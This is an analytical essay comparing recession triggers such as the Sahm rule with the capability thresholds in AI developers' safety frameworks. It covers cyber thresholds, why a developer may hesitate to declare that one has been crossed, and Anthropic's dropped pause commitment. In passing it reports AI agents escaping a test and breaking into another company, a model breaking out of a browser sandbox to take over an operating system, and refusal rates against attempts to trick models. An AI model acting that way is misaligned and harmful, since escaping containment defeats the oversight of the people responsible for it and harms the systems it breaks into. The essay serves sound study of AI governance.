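A 2025 Senate bill would abolish this waiting period and the insured-rate comparison with earlier years. It would also count people on extended benefits in the insured rate and let claimants finish their entitlement after the trigger switches off. According to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, thirteen extra weeks would be available when the state or national three-month average reached 5.5 percent, when the national average rose half a point from its 12-month low, or when the insured rate reached 5 percent. The half-point condition responds to a fast rise from a low level, while the fixed levels keep aid available if unemployment stays high without rising further.

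### A crisis too small for the national rate

All of these formulas can miss a severe loss of jobs in one group. If workers who make up 4 percent of the labour force go from 5 percent unemployment to 12 percent, while everyone else's rate stays the same, the national rate rises by 0.04 × 7 = 0.28 points, a little over half of what the Sahm rule requires. In a US labour force of about 170 million, that is about 480,000 more unemployed people, and the rule would not trigger. The same rise would trigger it only if the group made up at least about 7 percent of the labour force and the rise happened within a year.

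A state trigger may respond to the affected workers' job losses if those workers live close together. If they make up 15 percent of one state's labour force, for example, that state's unemployment rate rises by more than a point. But AI could affect the same occupations everywhere, and state triggers would then be hardly better than national ones.

Young workers may be losing jobs in a way the Sahm rule would miss. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. If that group were 3 percent of the labour force and everyone affected became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 points over almost three years, too gradually to trigger the rule.

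The insured rate would do even worse, because graduates who never get a first job normally can't claim unemployment benefits, so they aren't counted. Young people who give up looking for work and return to college aren't counted in the total rate either.

Other researchers doubt that AI is having much effect. In 2025, Yale's Budget Lab compared the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found no discernible disruption across the US labour market. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which hurt technology hiring at about the time chatbots arrived. In July, with unemployment at 4.2 percent, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had written that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the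 U.S. labor market".

McCrory's view and the payroll findings can both be right, since a large effect on a small group is a small effect on the whole market. The Danish results are harder to reconcile with them, although the Danish data cover average workers in exposed jobs more than people trying to find their first job. The safest reading for a trigger designer is that the national rate cannot settle the question.

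A trigger for the group itself would be easy to calculate. If a monthly survey reached 2,500 workers in the exposed group, it would measure a 5 percent unemployment rate to within about 0.9 points, so a rise to 12 percent would be unmistakable. Deciding in advance who belongs to the group is harder. If officials redraw the list of "exposed" occupations after the layoffs, they can choose whether the trigger fires. And if they watch hundreds of small occupations, some will cross the threshold by chance every month.

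### Triggers for job losses from AI

Anthropic has proposed the most specific plan among the AI companies. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends that the US government scale its response to the severity of disruption, with the national unemployment rate as "the primary trigger". The framework has three tiers, for unemployment at roughly 5 percent, at roughly 10 percent, and above historical peaks. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time.

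Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls high unemployment the "single strongest signal" that a large part of society is missing out on AI's benefits. The company also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, because people can keep their jobs while the jobs get worse. It gives no levels for those measures.

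The second tier is also a conditional commitment about AI itself. If disruption reached that level, Anthropic says it would support regulation and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers, provided the rules applied to everyone. But 10 percent is a very late trigger. In the recession after 2007, unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, 20 months after the Sahm rule's signal in February 2008 and four months after the recession had ended, and stayed there for one month. For the rate to rise from 4.2 percent to 10 percent, roughly ten million more Americans would have to be out of work.

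The top tier is vaguer because Anthropic does not say which peak it means. The highest monthly rate in the modern survey is 14.8 percent, from April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent. Anthropic also does not specify how many months to average or when each response should end, though it expects to phase out some measures if disruption becomes permanent.

Anthropic handles slow measures more sensibly. It wants every American to have an investment account that benefits from AI-driven growth, and it puts this proposal in the first tier because the accounts "must start before disruption is visible" to be worth much in later years. Unemployment is already close to 5 percent, so the accounts effectively have no trigger, which is right for a safeguard that takes years to build.

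OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its April proposals, suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when AI-driven disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but it doesn't define those thresholds. The Next Web (2026) reports that the support would phase out when conditions stabilise. In August, OpenAI funded outside groups to work on the details (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will connect indicators of disruption to policy playbooks, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation. Results are due in 2027.

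Four Democratic senators released a draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it as an expansion of the earlier unemployment insurance bill, with a new programme to support displaced workers while they retrain. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

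| Proposal | Metric | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | National unemployment rate | About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training |
| Anthropic, second tier | The same | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for affected industries, possible limits on the pace of displacement |
| Anthropic, third tier | The same | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes |
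| OpenAI, April 2026 | "AI-driven disruption" | Not given | Cash, training, wage insurance |
| Senate bill, 2025 | State or national unemployment rate, three-month average | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5% | 13, 26, 39 and 52 extra weeks of benefits |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Broad change in an occupation | Still in development | "Livelihood insurance" |

OpenAI's wording raises the question of whether AI caused the job losses, which the Senate's unemployment triggers avoid. Proving this for each worker or occupation would be slow, and the dispute over young workers suggests that experts might not agree for years. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects a special scheme for coders, modelled on US aid for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and calls for a safety net that works whatever the cause. That approach is also better for the trigger, because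 unemployed people need rent money whatever the reason they lost their jobs.

The right response to unemployment still depends on its cause. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was designed for temporary job loss, not for a structural change in the economy. A worker whose occupation has disappeared may need a new career more than another 13 weeks of benefits. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends better measurement of AI's effects alongside policies that officials can scale up or down. A government could therefore let unemployment alone trigger income support and use evidence about AI to decide what else to offer.

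### What carries over to AI safety

Anyone can calculate the Sahm rule, and that is its greatest strength. When the July 2024 figures came out, journalists and economists knew within minutes that the rule had been triggered, and they could argue in public about whether the signal was right. By contrast, Anthropic's November decision that its research acceleration threshold had been met depended on forecasts that outsiders could not see. A simple formula will sometimes be wrong, but people can find out why and correct it. It also helps that the statistical agency that measures unemployment has no stake in the payments.

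AI developers can test a proposed trigger on past models, as economists test theirs on past recessions. They would apply it to each model in order, using only the scores available at that model's release, and record when it fired and whether the safeguards would have been ready. This would expose a trigger that fires on every model or switches on and off between releases. As with the Sahm rule, a trigger's performance after publication is the better test, so developers should keep a public record of every time it fires afterwards and not quietly change the threshold when the result is inconvenient.

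An AI commitment could easily reproduce the faults of Extended Benefits. If a rule requires safeguards only when a model is much more capable than the one before, it would switch off when a dangerous model was followed by an equally dangerous one. The comparison with earlier years in Extended Benefits has the same fault. METR's template for smaller developers avoids a version of this by measuring growth in computing power since the last model tested, so that small increases add up. A count of blocked accounts could fail in the same way as the insured rate. If banned users moved to a service that the company doesn't monitor, the count would fall even though the number of people attempting misuse stayed the same.

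Safeguards also need their own rule for switching off. A developer might turn on misuse filters when it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and remove them only after two separate trials show that the model falls well below the dangerous level. A safeguard should stay on for a minimum period, but it should not have a minimum period off like the 13-week lockout.

However, economists have a much richer record to work with than AI developers do. The United States had eight recessions in 50 years, and a percentage point of unemployment meant roughly the same thing in 1974 as in 2024. AI benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, and there are no past AI catastrophes to test a trigger against. Developers can use past models to check how often a trigger would have fired, but not how often it would have missed a catastrophe. They may not even be able to tell which alarms were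 false, since the filters in place at the time may have prevented the harm.

Late payments also do some good. A worker whose benefits arrive two months late can still use them to pay off any debts they may have run up. Filters added two months after someone has used a model to start a pandemic can't undo it, so a safety trigger should be more sensitive than an economic one. With a threshold of 0.3 points instead of 0.5, the Sahm rule would have fired on the December 2007 figures, two months earlier, but it would also have given a false alarm in 2003. The earlier warning isn't worth a false alarm when each alarm costs 0.7 percent of GDP, but it would be for a safeguard that costs far less and has to be in place before an irreversible harm.

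## When companies with similar models have different triggers

AI companies write their own triggers, so two companies with similar models can have very different obligations. By contrast, everyone who applies the Sahm rule uses the same formula and the same unemployment figures. The companies' triggers differ most for hacking, where OpenAI has two thresholds, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none.

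### Cyber thresholds in three policies

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Threshold | "High": automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. "Critical": without human help, develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
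| Basis | What the model can do | Extra harm, compared with a world without generative AI | None |
| Response | High: safeguards before release, and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case before outside release, and security against insiders and well-resourced criminals | None specified |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework, but it was still applying these definitions in September.

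Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 then dropped the category. Eleven days earlier, the industry body Frontier Model Forum had published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which reported an emerging consensus on the core cyber thresholds. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but its policy does not tie any safeguards to the results. A separate compliance framework addresses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes some cyberattacks.

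OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm the model would add. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind staff and outside experts assessed this added harm by estimating the cost of each step in several past high-impact attacks and asking how far AI could reduce it.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of High without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose attackers attempt ten major attacks a year on hospitals and power companies, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $1 billion in damage. A new model can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, so it meets OpenAI's definition. But the attackers still need people to run the operation and collect the ransom, so the model cuts only part of their costs, which leads to two more attempts a year. The extra expected harm is 2 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $200 million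 a year. If "severe scale" in Google DeepMind's threshold meant $1 billion a year, the model would be far below it.

Expected harm is closer than capability to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure it before release. It depends on how many criminals would use the model and how quickly defenders would use it to fix their own systems. Testers can measure a capability in a week or two. A designer should therefore use estimates of harm to decide where to put the threshold, and a capability test to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues use their own harm estimates this way.

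Google DeepMind does have an earlier warning, an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, Google DeepMind must analyse the risk and form a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

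### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model that could complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network. No model had done this before 2026.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 23 April |
| Complete attacks | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Formal cyber threshold crossed | None, because Anthropic had none | OpenAI's "High" |

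OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, applied safeguards against misuse, opened a "Trusted Access" programme for vetted users and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues call this "a functioning threshold commitment". They judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. It had solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises and found a previously unknown vulnerability without human help. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the results did not trigger anything in it.

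The gap between the models is smaller than it looks. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference of four or more successes about one time in six, and their average progress was the same. The figure of 6 out of 10 also comes from a later evaluation. In AISI's April report, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts, practically the same as GPT-5.5. This similarity makes the difference in obligations harder to justify.

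The other correction is that an earlier model than GPT-5.5 had already triggered OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High in cyber in February. That model was probably GPT-5.3 Codex, which failed to complete the simulated attack in any of ten runs. OpenAI's trigger therefore fired about two months before one of its models could pass this test, and the company had been improving its safeguards since February.

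Anthropic responded to the danger by withholding Mythos Preview from general release and giving access to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI was less strict with GPT-5.5, which it put on sale with safeguards. A formal threshold could have weakened Anthropic's response. If its policy had copied OpenAI's High level, Anthropic could have added filters, released the model and truthfully said that it had kept its commitment.

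### What a written trigger would have added

A written trigger lets people prepare. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' score on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. Customers and defenders could see what would follow if the rise continued, but nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out from its policy that it would withhold its next model.

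Naming a test in a policy also gives outsiders something to check. AISI could run the test and announce whether a model had passed. If the policy names no test, AISI can publish the same result, but readers can only argue about whether the company's judgement was sensible.

A written trigger also applies to the next model. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, then put Mythos 5 on general release in June with cyber safeguards. Those safeguards may well be good enough, but Anthropic had not stated in its policy how good they had to be before it could stop restricting such models.

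The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and the higher one, Critical, "extremely high". Less than 16 months after OpenAI published the rewritten framework, its staff concluded they could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, the day after the decision. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system using previously unknown flaws.

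Outsiders could compare each of these steps with a definition from 2025. But crossing the highest cyber threshold at any of the three companies delayed the model only briefly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking functions for vetted users. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Those safeguards may justify the release. A formal trigger makes a company's response easier to predict and check, but not necessarily stricter.

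### Surveys of twelve policies

The differences extend well beyond cyber. In December 2025, METR read the twelve published policies and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven promised to test for a model's full capabilities, and a low score is not very reassuring without such testing.

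METR counted elements that were present, regardless of their quality. It included Anthropic among the companies with thresholds and among those covering cyber, although Anthropic's cyber threshold was still undecided. The counts are also out of date because Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure quality more finely. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

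| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column is the most useful for a designer. A company cannot easily dismiss a practice as impossible if a competitor has already promised it, and the twelve companies could improve their governance much further just by copying each other. They have less to copy in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

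The absolute scores are less informative. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that the scoring involves judgement. They also scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A total score can hide a gap, as an average of test results can. For example, the company with the best score in 2025 had no cyber threshold in its policy when Mythos Preview arrived.

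### When a company's duties depend on its rivals

Some commitments also change when a competitor acts. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

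Google DeepMind has a similar provision. The company measures a model's extra harm against a world without generative AI, so the trigger does not become harder to set off as other models improve. But when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker protections. If one does, DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

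The reasoning is partly right, because an attacker can go to whichever company has the weakest filters. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and their filters stop a given attacker 95, 90 and 60 percent of the time. An attacker who tries each model once succeeds with at least one 49 percent of the time. If the two stricter companies relax their filters to 65 percent, they are still more protective than the third, but the attacker's chance rises to 75 percent. Relaxing the stricter filters would make no difference only if attackers could always get what they wanted from the weakest model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the change in this example, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Its account of Astra's safeguards does not rely on the clause.

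Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. They cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
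- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The third clause could spread good practice, since one company's improvement would put pressure on another. The second is much harder to trigger, because a single secretive competitor could prevent it. If each of four competitors had a 70 percent chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only 24 percent. The first two clauses also apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so they would not have covered Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

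Anthropic may still go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, on the grounds that its own models add little to it. It must then explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers who thought the old version was unconditional had missed this warning.

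Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, even when the combined risk from all the releases is large. A company that keeps a clause tied to competitors' actions should at least have an outside body confirm what the rival has done and whether overall risk would rise. A fixed minimum standard for all companies would limit the damage further.

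### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues intend their lowest cyber level, a first complete run of the 32-step attack, as a minimum threshold for every company. Each company would test with the same software around the model and the same token budget, but could set stricter thresholds.

The rule has to specify the token budget for testing. Models do better with more compute, so a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing with a smaller budget. In one set of tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

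They chose the first success as the level because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5 percent, which someone would have to justify. Under this rule, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have needed stronger safeguards in April.

An auditor would also have to check the safeguards, because trusted access works only as well as the company can verify identities, notice misuse, resist attempts to trick the model, and protect accounts and model weights from theft. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricted access would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure from public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That figure depends on their illustrative inputs. An audit could use it as a target to test against, but no company is known to meet it.

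The lowest level is already out of date for leading developers. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, so we learn nothing new when another frontier model finishes an easier one. The minimum would now matter mainly for developers a few months behind. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI found, they would have reached the level of April's models between August and November. Their developers cannot restrict access after release, and users can remove the safeguards, so requiring strong safeguards at this level would amount to banning the publication of their weights. Lawmakers should debate such a ban openly rather than let it be a side effect of a technical standard.

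### The cost of fixing a poor test in place

Companies that agree on a test may also keep its faults. The simulated attack starts from a fixed point of entry, so it does not measure how well a model breaks in. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are different skills that improve at different rates, so a model could be excellent at finding flaws in browsers and still fail to cross a company network.

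Tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. A company can replace a test in weeks, but a regulator might need to consult the industry and rewrite a rule. If that took 18 months and capability doubled every 4.7 months, capability would grow about 14-fold in the meantime.

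Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2024 when it stopped setting its tests in advance. It argued that tests set in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This argument is sound, but there is also a sound case against leaving the choice to the company, since Anthropic's freedom to change its tests also let it make "high concern" much harder to reach on the DNA-screening test between June and September.

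A law could avoid much of the problem by defining the dangerous capability and letting an independent technical body choose the test. The body would review the test at least once a year and run the old and new versions side by side on the same models. Safeguards would stay on during the change. Including a secret set of test networks in the test would make it harder for developers to train models to pass it, but would also make the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

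Companies could also treat the minimum as all they need to do. The shared test should therefore be used to determine which developers have to justify their safeguards, not whether those safeguards are adequate. Similarly, Anthropic recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

No organisation has that power yet. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling below a shared standard, so a company that leaves out a threshold cannot be fined for ignoring it. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU code or a successor to the Californian law could provide that power. Until then, outside testers can publish results on a common test for every model they get access to, so readers can see which companies would have had to act.

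## Making sure something happens when the trigger fires

A test result has no effect until somebody with authority declares that a model has crossed the threshold, and better tests cannot remove the delay before that declaration. At the large AI companies, the person who makes it works for the developer, which also wrote the threshold and can rewrite it.

A company can disclose quickly that a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" and announced this the next day. Anthropic took longer. It privately thought in August that it had plausibly crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, but did not declare the threshold met until November.

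### Why a company may hesitate to declare

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs *C*, the price of the safeguards that follow. If the model has crossed and the company stays silent, it can expect to lose *L* in lawsuits, customers and reputation. A company that weighs only its own costs will declare when

*q* > *C* / *L*

With some invented costs, the rule gives these results:

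| Response | Cost to the company | Declares above, if *L* is $20 billion | Declares above, if *L* is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | $0.2 billion | 1% | 0.4% |
| Six-month pause | $10 billion | 50% | 20% |

If the tests never make the company more than 40 percent sure, in the middle column it installs filters and never pauses. An expensive response raises the standard of evidence, even if everyone is honest. Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the company rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds.

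A commitment has to specify who declares that a threshold has been crossed, who bears the burden of proof, what happens while the evidence is unclear, and how the rule can change. The burden of proof matters most when tests are ambiguous. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests clear 50 harmless models but are inconclusive for the other 50, including all 10 dangerous ones. Requiring proof of danger before safeguards apply would leave the 10 dangerous models without them, while requiring safeguards until the developer proves safety would impose them unnecessarily on 40 harmless models.

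### The pause commitment and its replacement

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause. The February 2026 rewrite removed that language.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
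|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training and deployment | No promise to pause; publish an assessment of the risk |
| Safeguards set out in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | A company commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for two years of progress in one |
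| Duty at the first research threshold | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a published roadmap |

The roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. The new policy also introduced the regular risk reports, which cover some models that only staff use. An outside expert must review a report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

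Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about future ones.

### Hard to read, or too expensive to obey?

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher levels required safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. The first reason concerns the commitment's trigger and the last concerns the response it requires, so they call for different remedies.

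In biology, Anthropic turned on its filters as a precaution despite the ambiguity, which did weaken its case for action by others. A perfect test would have fixed that, but Anthropic would still have faced a response it thought too burdensome to carry out. If the response had been less burdensome, the company could have taken it without a clear test result, as it did with the filters. The burden of the response therefore explains the end of the pause commitment better than ambiguity does.

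The case that the response was impractical rests partly on the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites as saying that its top security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw no way to reach the required protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. But version 3.0 also made the next-highest standard, SL4, a recommendation, and RAND's statement does not show that SL4 is impossible. For SL4, the argument is that Anthropic would fall behind less careful rivals.

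Anthropic has since tested part of that argument. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's share price proves little. A short pause by one company was evidently possible, but a company that can pause for six weeks may not be able to pause for two years.

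### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics say Anthropic broke a promise that people had based decisions on, including where to work. One recalls staff insisting more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. A more fundamental objection is that if the leadership can change the conditions for a pause whenever it disagrees with them, the real condition was always that the leadership wanted to pause.

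The escape clause that Anthropic's defenders point to also changed, as Williams and Freund document. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer heading recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to think it was close to unconditional, and more reason than someone who joined the company in 2025.

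Karnofsky regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral promise, and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone in the current climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. Karnofsky may be right, but the original policy committed Anthropic to safeguards or a pause, whatever its drafters hoped for. Early readers can fairly call the change a broken promise, even if the new policy is better.

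Williams and Freund came round to thinking that it might be. At first they disliked the change, because dropping the pause makes it likelier that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also fault the company for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they compared three courses:

1. Keep the commitment and honour it, at the price of falling behind.
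2. Keep it and use the escape clause, which would reward Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. Drop it openly and publish more.

They prefer the third. But the incentive they see in the second still exists, since Anthropic can go ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to the industry's risk. They also note that the company sets its own goals and chooses its own redactions, so it is largely "grading its own homework".

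They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI had not done so by August, when it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

### Do thresholds move when models get close?

Critics also charge that companies loosen a threshold just as a model is about to reach it. The dates make it possible to check.

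| Date | Company | Change | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Three months before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher | Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold |
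| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops cyber operations, for which it had not yet set a threshold | Six weeks before Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Specifies that a "doubling" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | CB-2 now requires a model to stand in for scarce experts, not just help a team significantly | On a literal reading, Mythos Preview had met the old wording |
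| By September 2026 | Anthropic | "High concern" on the DNA-screening test requires all ten pathogens instead of one | Mythos 5.1 scored one out of ten |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Keeps its 2025 definition of "Critical" | Astra met it |

The charge fits Anthropic fairly well. Each of its five changes removed a possible trigger or made one harder to set off, at least in part, and each came when models were near that trigger. But the February rewrite also added a risk category for sabotage, and the June wording of CB-2 made that threshold easier to cross in one respect.

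OpenAI's record is mixed. Its 2025 clause made its duties more flexible shortly before they began to matter, but it did not rely on that clause for Astra. It also kept its definition of Critical when that definition was about to become a disadvantage. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to respond to an early alert by moving the alert threshold.

None of this proves bad faith. People read a definition most closely when a model is about to meet it, so honest corrections will cluster at the same moment as convenient ones. The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. Even honest editing will tend to loosen the rules, because a threshold that fires too easily costs the company money, which gives it a reason to look for mistakes in the wording. A threshold that fires too late causes the company no trouble until something goes wrong, so mistakes of that kind stay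 in the text.

Companies should correct a badly worded threshold. The old wording of CB-2 is a good example, because many models met it on a literal reading. Keeping a bad definition for the sake of consistency would discredit the whole policy.

A company can correct a trigger's definition without applying the correction to the model that exposed the problem. If it proposes new wording after seeing the results, it should judge that model by the old wording, keep the safeguards the old wording requires, and use the new definition from the next model onwards.

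### Commitments people would have written in 2020

One proposal would retroactively apply the commitments people would have written in 2020, so that nobody with a current stake in the wording chooses it. Many people in 2020 would probably have said that a developer should stop until it understood what was going on if its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, or if it announced that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Both things happened in 2026, and development mostly continued.

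The idea is appealing because it counters habituation. Each new model is only a little more alarming than the last, so people who follow the field closely may never reach a point where stopping seems natural.

Hardly anyone wrote such commitments down, so each side can imagine the ones it likes. People in 2020 would also have chosen some poor triggers. Many lists would surely have included a model that beats experts on virology questions, yet in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Nor could people in 2020 have accounted for safeguards invented since. Imagined commitments are useful for prompting a review, but they are too easy to invent to be binding.

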